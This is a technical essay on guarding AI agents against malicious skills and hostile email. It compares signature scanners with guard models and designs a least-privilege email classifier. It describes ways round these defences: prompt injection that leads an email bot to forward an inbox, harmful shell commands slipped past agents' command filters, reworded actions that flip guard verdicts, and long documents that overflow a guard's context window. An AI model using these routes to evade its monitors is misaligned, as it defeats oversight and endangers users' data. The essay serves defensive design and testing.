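Not all signatures have VirusTotal's low false-positive rate. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested large public collections of YARA rules on 140 skills. The rules caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones. Harmless skills set off an average of 106 alerts each, compared with 60 for malicious ones. Rules for suspicious behaviour often match ordinary software, which rarely happens with rules for one known program.

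A model doesn't always improve on the rules. Truong-Le and colleagues added a small model, Qwen3 8B, to Cisco's scanner and ran it on their own machine. The scanner then caught 68 malicious skills instead of 73 and flagged 40 harmless ones instead of 33. Running a model locally avoids disclosing the content, but a company that can't run a large model may have to accept a weaker one.

Models can also fail on unfamiliar material by flagging too much of it. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple text classifiers on skills from some sources and tested them on skills from others. The best one still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.4% on familiar sources to 62.4% on new ones. On the new sources, Cisco's fixed rules flagged 1.1% of harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones. The classifiers were far simpler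 than a language model, so the increase may not be as large for language models. Even so, a company should test any guard on its own documents before letting it block them.

Different methods also tend to flag different skills. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. The scanners were VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a model. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by a single scanner. VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which scanner was right.

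OpenClaw, which runs the ClawHub registry, shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and weighs them with other evidence, so SkillSpector can't block a skill on its own. This limit makes sense for any scanner that flags a large share of harmless files, because automatic deletion would destroy legitimate work with each false alarm.

### AI-Infra-Guard: version matching beside a model judge

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, uses the two methods for different jobs. One part identifies AI software running on a network and compares it with more than 1,600 known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (September 2026). That part's false positives depend only on how accurately it identifies the software and version. Another part uses a language model to judge whether a skill looks malicious.

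The model judge's false-positive rate ranged from 1.20% to 18.67%, depending on which model the customer used. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* says the public scores use a fixed tenth of a set of 5,520 labelled samples. That tenth contains 556 skills, of which 166 are harmless. Help Net Security attributes the rates to the full set, but they match 2 and 31 false alarms among those 166 harmless skills. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.3% to 4.3% and 13% to 25%, so the models clearly differ, although the exact rates are uncertain.

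In Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest false-positive rate, so a stronger general-purpose model is not necessarily a better judge. Tencent built both the scanner and the benchmark, but the test by Guo and colleagues offers an outside check. They ran a different model on 4,000 harmless skills and got a false-positive rate of 15.5%, which is within Tencent's range.

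On a marketplace with 10,000 harmless skills, the lowest rate would produce about 120 false alarms and the highest about 1,870. A company that switches models without testing could therefore get 15 times as many false alarms, even if the rest of the scanner stays the same. Changing the model should require the same approval as changing the enforcer's rules.

The scanner's own permissions also need attention because its model judge reads files that attackers may have written. Zhuque Lab now puts those files in a marked block and tells the model to treat them as data, but calls this "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". The open-source version has no login and holds the API keys for every model it evaluates, so Zhuque Lab recommends putting a password-protected proxy and a firewall in front of it.

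A designer could also run the two parts separately. The version matcher needs access to the company's internal services but doesn't need to read a stranger's skill. The model judge needs to read the skill and call a model, but it doesn't need access to the internal network.

### Repeatability and explanations

A signature scanner returns the same verdict whenever it applies the same rules to the same file. A guard model may not, especially if a provider hosts and updates it. Even a fixed model can change its verdict when text is reworded without changing its meaning.

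*ToolRosetta* (2026) tested guard models by rewriting an agent's proposed actions in a different programming syntax. Four of the five specialised guards changed some of their verdicts. TS-Guard's rate of changed verdicts was 15.6 percentage points higher than after a placebo change, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless actions) fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, changed no verdicts on the AgentDojo tasks. An attacker who can retry may eventually get a favourable verdict from an unstable guard, so the enforcer should save each verdict with the file's hash and reuse it when the same file returns.

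A signature match is also easier to explain, because the scanner can report which rule matched and where, and anyone can check the file. The match doesn't prove that the file is harmful, as the YARA results show. A language model can give a fuller reason, such as a mismatch between a skill's purpose and its requests, but the reason may be wrong or contain the attacker's words. Truong-Le and colleagues ask their model to cite evidence from the files or from a test run, so that a person can check its reasoning.

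A signature scanner can give the agent the name of the matching rule as a reason code, but not the matched text, because that text came from the untrusted file.

### Content that each method can misread

Some AI coding agents use a form of signature scanning, in which a filter compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns before the agent runs it. But the shell can transform the command's text before executing it, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter inspected.

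*GuardFall*, a 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, examined eleven open-source agents and found a way to get harmful commands through in ten of them. The ten agents failed for different reasons, although SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) presents the result as a failure of command filters. Three had filters that matched the raw text, and the researchers got past all three. Two had filters that split the command into its parts first, which stopped more attacks but not all. The others had no such filter, or relied on human approval or a sandbox that users can turn off. In each case, the attack worked only if the agent's model proposed the harmful command and a setting let it run without approval or outside the sandbox.

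The remaining agent, Continue, did better because its filter interprets more of the command and asks the user about parts it can't resolve. In the default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 test commands. In automatic mode, where nobody answers the questions, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. Such a filter is useful for deciding when to ask a person, but it can't safely be the only barrier between an agent and a user's whole account. The command should also run with few permissions.

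Guard models may instead miss content because they can't read a whole document at once. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Overflow* that some guards, including Prompt Guard 2, read only 512 tokens at a time, while the model they protect may read hundreds of thousands. For a longer document, the system either cuts off the end or splits the text into segments and scores each one separately.

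Truncating a document leaves its end unchecked. Splitting it into segments prevents the guard from relating sentences in different segments, and can increase false positives. A harmless document of 10,000 tokens has 20 segments. If each segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one flagged segment blocks the document, the chance of wrongly blocking it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

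The system should pass the agent only the text the guard has read. If a guard reaches its limit, the system should hold the rest of the document for another check.

### Updates and the CrowdStrike outage

Signature scanners need frequent updates because each new attack may need a new rule. Companies often treat these updates as data, which they can release faster than a new version of the program. But detection data can be as dangerous as code. In July 2024, a faulty update of this kind from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

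On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a widespread outage by sending new detection data to its software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values. The part of the system that validated the data expected 21 values, but the software supplied only 20 to the part that interpreted it. When a new rule used the 21st value, the interpreter read past the end of the list.

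That error crashed the Windows kernel and so the whole computer, according to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024). The company says an attacker could not have used the flaw to run code or gain privileges. Recovery still took days, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that CrowdStrike then added checks on the number of inputs and on whether the interpreter stays within the list. Those checks address this particular mistake, but the damage was so great because the interpreter could crash the kernel. If the interpreter ran in an ordinary process, the same mistake would stop only the scanner, and the enforcer could fail open or closed as its rules require. Software that monitors a whole computer may need some code in the kernel, but a guard that checks emails or web pages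 does not.

A separate updater should download the signatures, check who issued them and write them to disk, so the scanner doesn't need network access or permission to change its own rules. The company can send each update to a few machines first. A change to a guard model or its policy is more likely to shift verdicts unnoticed than to cause a crash, so the company should run the new version on a saved set of labelled files before relying on it.

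### Cost and resource exhaustion

Pattern matching usually takes much less time and money than running a large model. In the system that Truong-Le and colleagues built, several models investigate each skill together. When they had only the skill's contents to work from, they took a median of 320 seconds. At that rate, checking 10,000 skills one at a time would take 37 days. A small classifier is far faster because it produces only a score. Prices also vary widely between models. Tencent Zhuque Lab reports that GLM-5.1 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, at less than a tenth of the cost.

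An attacker can make either method use far more computing resources. A small archive can unpack into an enormous one, and some regular expressions take a very long time on particular inputs. Text crafted to prolong a guard model's reasoning can make it run far longer than usual. The decoder and pattern matcher therefore need limits on memory, processor time and unpacked size. A guard model needs a maximum output length, and an API key for a hosted model needs a spending limit.

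### Combining the two, and which should run first

The simplest ways to combine two scanners are to block a file if either flags it, or only if both do. Suppose VirusTotal and AI-Infra-Guard made errors independently, at the rates Guo and colleagues measured.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags the skill | 0.784 × 0.134 = 10.5% | 1 − (0.999 × 0.845) = 15.6% |
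| Block only if both flag it | 1 − (0.216 × 0.866) = 81.3% | 0.001 × 0.155 = 0.02% |

Adding VirusTotal under the first rule slightly reduces misses and adds almost no false alarms, because its signatures rarely match harmless files. The benefit disappears with a less precise scanner. Guo and colleagues also paired scanners for malicious software packages with prompt injection detectors. Under the first rule, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. Under the second rule, the pairs that produced no false alarms caught 5% of the malicious skills or fewer.

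A system can instead use signatures to choose which files to send to a language model. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a system that filters files this way. It outperformed a scanner that sent every file to the same model, while making a third as many model calls. The scanner did worse partly because its cautious fixed rules limited the model's verdict. The drawback of filtering is that files the filter clears never reach the model, so an attacker only has to get past the filter.

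The model can also read the scanner's findings, though more evidence doesn't always help. Truong-Le and colleagues varied the evidence they gave the same model judge about the 140 skills.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and a record of a sandbox run | 63 | 5 |
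| All three | 68 | 5 |

When pattern matches were the only extra evidence, the model became so cautious that it missed most attacks. The record of sandbox activity helped far more, as it did for the approver that Wu and colleagues tested on scripts.

A model can also write signatures before any scanning begins. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system in which a model does this from known malicious packages. An ordinary matcher then applies the signatures, so the model never reads the files that the company scans and doesn't need to run for each one. An attacker might still plant text in a sample to produce a bad signature, so someone should test each signature on harmless files before release.

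Signature scans should usually run before the model, once a sandboxed decoder has opened the file. They are quick, and a match with a specific signature for known malware is strong enough evidence to quarantine the file without running a model. The model shouldn't be able to override that match, or an attacker who fools the model would also get past the signature. A match with a broad rule is weaker evidence and should only prompt further checks.

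If no specific signature matches, the file should go to the guard model, because signatures miss many new attacks. Checking signatures first does little for privacy. Most private documents are harmless and match nothing, so nearly all of them would still reach the model. A company that can't share them needs to run the model on its own machines or remove private details first. If a file contains scripts and the model can't determine whether they are malicious, the system can run them in a disposable sandbox with no outbound network access and judge what they do.

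## Setting the permissions of a tool-output classifier, step by step

Suppose a company's AI assistant can search an employee's mail and send replies. A tool-output classifier has to check each email and its attachments before the assistant reads them. The quickest way to build this is as a single service that holds the mailbox token (the credential for the employee's account), decodes attachments, calls a guard model and deletes whatever the model flags. Splitting the service into five parts greatly limits what an attacker gains by hijacking any one part, but it does little about a wrong verdict.

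### What the mailbox token allows

On Gmail, a service that deletes messages needs a much more powerful token. According to Google's *Method: users.messages.delete*, deletion is immediate and permanent, and it requires full access to the mailbox. Full access, as Google defines it, lets anyone who hijacks the service read, write, send and permanently delete all the user's mail.

Google recommends moving messages to the trash instead of permanently deleting them. A service that only moves or labels messages can use a narrower permission called "modify", which excludes permanent deletion but still includes sending mail. Google's *Method: users.messages.modify* lists no narrower permission for changing a message's labels. Microsoft's permission to read and write shared mail includes deletion but not sending, according to *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, an entry in an online guide to Microsoft's permissions.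 With either provider, a program that only quarantines messages gets a token that allows other actions, so the program's own code has to block them.

### Five parts with separate permissions

The split version handles each message in five steps.

1. The fetcher copies a new message and gives the copy a job number.
2. The decoder extracts the text and saves it in a store where no part can change it afterwards.
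3. The classifier reads the saved text and returns allow, block or unsure.
4. The enforcer releases the saved text to the assistant, withholds it, or moves the original message to quarantine.
5. The log records the job number, the verdict and the action.

| Part | May read | May return | May call | May change | Why it needs this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | The mailbox, with a read-only token | One raw message and a job number | The mail provider | The list of jobs | Someone has to copy the message, and the enforcer must be able to find the original |
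| Decoder | One raw message | Plain text | Nothing | One new text file | The classifier can't read a PDF or an archive |
| Classifier | That text and the policy | One of three verdicts | The model | Nothing | It has to run the model on the text and report the result |
| Enforcer | The verdict, the list of jobs and the company's rules | The saved text, to the assistant | The mail provider | The folder of one message | It has to apply the rules and carry out the verdict |
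| Log | Entries from the other parts | Nothing to the other parts | Nothing | Its own file, by adding entries | Investigators need a record that a hijacked part can't erase |

If another company hosts the model, the classifier calls it through the separate service that holds the API key.

The classifier should not specify which message the enforcer acts on. *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes how Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, handles a similar problem. Chromium's developers assume that an attacker may control a renderer, the sandboxed process that displays a web page, and forge its messages. The trusted browser process therefore bases security decisions on its own records, such as which website it assigned to that renderer. The enforcer can likewise record which classifier process is handling which job and apply the verdict only to that job.

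The assistant's search tool must return only text that the enforcer has released. If the assistant had its own mailbox token, it could open messages that no guard had checked.

### Who reads the log

An attacker may control parts of every log entry, including the subject line, the attachment's name and any explanation from the classifier. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model controls all of its output. A model's summary of the log is therefore untrusted too.

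The log should contain job numbers, hashes, verdicts and reason codes by default. If investigators need the full text, the company can keep it in a separate store with fewer readers. A web page that displays log entries should show them as plain text so the browser doesn't run code from a subject line. A model that reads the log should not be able to send messages or change the guard's rules.

### Chromium's Rule of 2 and Meta's Agents Rule of Two

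Two rules of thumb help to check the table of permissions. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy input, which has a complex format or comes from a source nobody has verified
- an unsafe programming language, such as C or C++, in which a bug can let input corrupt the program's memory
- high privilege, which includes running under a person's own account.

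Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that handles untrusted input, is written in an unsafe language, and runs with high privilege. A programmer can switch to a safer language, verify the source of the input, or move the risky work into a sandboxed process that returns a simple result. The trusted process can parse that result safely, but the value may still be harmful. For example, a file path may point outside its permitted folder.

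Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to prompt injection. Within one session, an AI agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a spam message could instruct an email bot to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the bot read mail only from trusted senders (which removes A), run it without real data (which removes B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (which removes C).

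Chromium's rule covers bugs in the code that handles the input, and Meta's covers instructions in it that a model might follow. The email checker is exposed to both risks.

| Part | Chromium's rule | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single service | All three, if it decodes files with C or C++ libraries | All three |
| Fetcher | Untrustworthy input and high privilege, so it needs a memory-safe language | A and B |
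| Decoder | Untrustworthy input and often an unsafe language, so it needs a sandbox | A, and B for one message |
| Classifier | The same as the decoder | A, and B for one message |
| Enforcer | High privilege, with a verdict simple enough to parse safely | All three on a strict reading |
| Log | Untrustworthy input, so it needs low privilege or a memory-safe language | A and B for any model that reads it, so that model must not have C |
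| Assistant | Depends on its software | All three, so sending needs a check |

A decoder can satisfy Chromium's rule and still be unsafe. *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw in Unstructured, a library that extracts text from documents. A hostile Outlook message could make the library overwrite any file on the machine, even though the affected package was written for Python, a memory-safe language. The decoder therefore needs a sandbox whatever language it is written in.

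The enforcer is the hardest part to classify under Meta's rule, because an attacker may control the verdict it receives, and it can both access and change the mailbox. But Meta wrote the rule for AI agents, and the enforcer contains no model, so a document can't give it new instructions. Its fixed code can serve as the reliable check, provided it moves only the message under inspection and someone can undo the move.

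Meta's rule is also too lenient about agents that have properties A and C. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data, but he later objected that an agent with A and C can still do harm without any private data. For example, an enforcer that can't read any emails could still hide an urgent one. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

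The assistant still has all three properties after the classifier has checked the incoming mail, because an "allow" verdict doesn't make a stranger's email trustworthy. After the assistant has read outside mail, it should send email only to recipients the employee has already approved, or first show the employee the draft and the address.

### Three failures in both versions

| Failure | Harm with one service | Harm with five parts |
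|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits the decoder | The attacker can read, send and permanently delete all the employee's mail, steal the model's API key and falsify the log | The attacker can read one message and replace its extracted text |
| An attacker makes the classifier allow | The assistant reads hostile text and may send private mail to the attacker | The assistant reads the same text but can't send to a new address without approval |
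| An attacker makes the classifier block | The service permanently deletes the message, or someone else's if the model chooses which one | One message stays in quarantine until someone restores it |

An attacker who controls the decoder can replace a hostile email's text with harmless text to get the email allowed. This achieves little against the assistant, because the enforcer releases the harmless text that the classifier read. The employee may still open the original attachment, so the system shouldn't label it as safe. Starting a fresh decoder for each message keeps a hijacked decoder from reading the next person's mail.

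Splitting the service does not by itself protect against a false "allow", because the hostile text reaches the assistant in both versions. The difference in the table comes entirely from the limit on sending. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analyses contest data that shows why that limit is necessary. In the first phase, contestants submitted 370,724 attacks on an email assistant. About half got past the defences, and 0.8% of the total, or about 3,000 attacks, fully succeeded.

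A false "block" can also delete a customer's order if the order is in a reply that quotes an attacker's text. This may happen with the single service. In the split version, the employee can restore the reply, though the order may be late. An attacker could also send many suspicious messages to hide a real alarm, so the enforcer should have a daily limit on how many messages it moves. After that, it should leave flagged messages in the inbox, keep withholding their flagged text from the assistant, and alert a person.

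### How many of the alarms would be false

Suppose 10,000 items arrive each day and 10 are hostile. The classifier misses 10% of the hostile items and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged items (9 out of 109) are hostile, although the classifier labels about 99% of all items correctly. Harmless mail is so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

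With automatic deletion, the company would lose about 100 legitimate messages a day, or more than 36,000 a year. To lose no more than one a day, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. With quarantine, the company could recover those messages, but a reviewer would need nearly two hours a day to check all 109 quarantined messages at one minute each, and might start approving them without looking.

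The classifier is there to protect the assistant, so most flagged messages can stay in the employee's inbox while the enforcer withholds their text from the assistant. The enforcer can reserve quarantine for stronger evidence, such as a specific malware signature. A company that never quarantines mail can remove the enforcer's mailbox token.

The assumed miss rate is optimistic for many detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on what an agent's tools return. One set of tests used AgentDojo and another used τ-bench, which simulates customer service. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, some typical results were:

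| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Expected misses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0 to 2 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 3 to 4 |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 5 to 10 |

PIGuard had caught 95.1% of attacks on another benchmark, and its training data also included material from that benchmark's developers. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker would probably get more attacks through.

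False-positive rates varied even more. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day. PIGuard flagged a message that only confirmed a password change. Removing the field names around the data cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, so the format of the decoder's output matters. A company should measure both error rates on its own mail, in the format the classifier will receive.

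A single threshold may not suit every action. Hashmi and colleagues set a sensitive threshold for sending items to a reviewer and a strict one for blocking an action or asking the user to confirm it. They measured false positives on harmless texts chosen for their suspicious wording, so the rates for ordinary mail should be lower. The sensitive threshold flagged 27.7% of these texts and caught every attack in a set from NVIDIA. The strict threshold flagged 2.1% of the texts and caught 2.3% of the same attacks. A threshold strict enough to justify deletion may therefore miss nearly every attack, and a sensitive one is practical only if its mistakes are easy to undo.

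### What happens when a guard opens links

None of the five parts opens links. A company may want to add a part that opens them to catch phishing pages, but opening a link can have side effects, a problem mailing lists have had for years.

Many mailing lists put an unsubscribe link in a message's header. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that anti-spam software often fetched these links automatically and unsubscribed people by accident. Senders couldn't distinguish the software's requests from a person's, so they added a confirmation page, which made it harder for people to unsubscribe.

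RFC 8058, a standard by Levine and Herkula, separates opening an unsubscribe link from unsubscribing. Web software normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request. The standard requires a POST request containing a fixed piece of text to unsubscribe in one click, and mail software must not send that request without the user's consent. So a scanner that only makes GET requests shouldn't unsubscribe anyone from a list that follows the standard.

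The standard doesn't cover links in the body of an email. A GET request to one might confirm an account, accept an invitation or use up a single-use login link. Levine and Herkula also warn that an unsubscribe request can show a sender that an address is valid. A malicious sender can also fill messages with links to someone else's server, so that spam filters send that server unwanted requests. The filter is then a confused deputy, because the attacker is using its network access.

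If the company opens links, a separate component should do so in a disposable sandbox without cookies, logins or access to internal services. Ordinary code should extract the links, because a hijacked classifier could put private text in an address it writes. The link opener should skip unsubscribe links and limit requests per message and per website. These limits reduce side effects, but a GET request can still trigger an action on a badly designed site, so it is safer to leave ordinary links unopened and check their addresses against a list of known phishing sites.

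### Tests a team can run

The most useful test replaces the classifier with a stub, a tiny program that always returns the same verdict. This lets a team test what a hijacked classifier could do without finding a way to hijack it. Chromium's *Security for Agents* describes a similar tool for security researchers, a setting that simulates a hijacked renderer by letting a web page's code call the browser's internal functions.

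- With a stub that always allows, send the assistant an email asking it to forward a test document to a new address. No mail should leave without approval.
- With a stub that always blocks, send several hundred harmless messages. The enforcer should stop at its daily limit and alert someone, and the team should be able to restore every message.
- With a stub that returns nothing, a very long answer or an unlisted verdict, check that the assistant doesn't receive the text.

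To test the decoder's isolation, run a small program inside its sandbox that tries to reach an outside website, look up a domain name, contact the mail provider and connect to the company's internal services. Every attempt should fail. Then run the same program outside the sandbox, where the attempts should succeed. If they fail there too, the first result may only mean that the program was broken.

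The team can check for unexpected leaks by planting fake passwords in another email, the fetcher's settings and the enforcer's settings, then processing a batch of hostile test messages. Each place should have a different password so that the team can tell where a leak began. None of the passwords should appear in outgoing mail, network traffic, requests to the model's provider or the log. But searching for the exact passwords would miss an encoded copy or one that leaked a bit at a time through verdicts, so the team should also run a program under the decoder's and classifier's accounts to confirm that neither can read any of the passwords.

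Each credential needs its own test. The fetcher's token should not be able to move or send a message. On Gmail, the enforcer's token can send mail because "modify" allows it, so the team has to test whether anything outside the enforcer can obtain the token or make the enforcer send mail. A program that writes to the log should not be able to edit or erase earlier entries.

The team should run these tests on the live configuration and repeat them whenever someone adds a file type or changes a setting, because one tool left outside the sandbox can defeat it, as happened at CodeRabbit.
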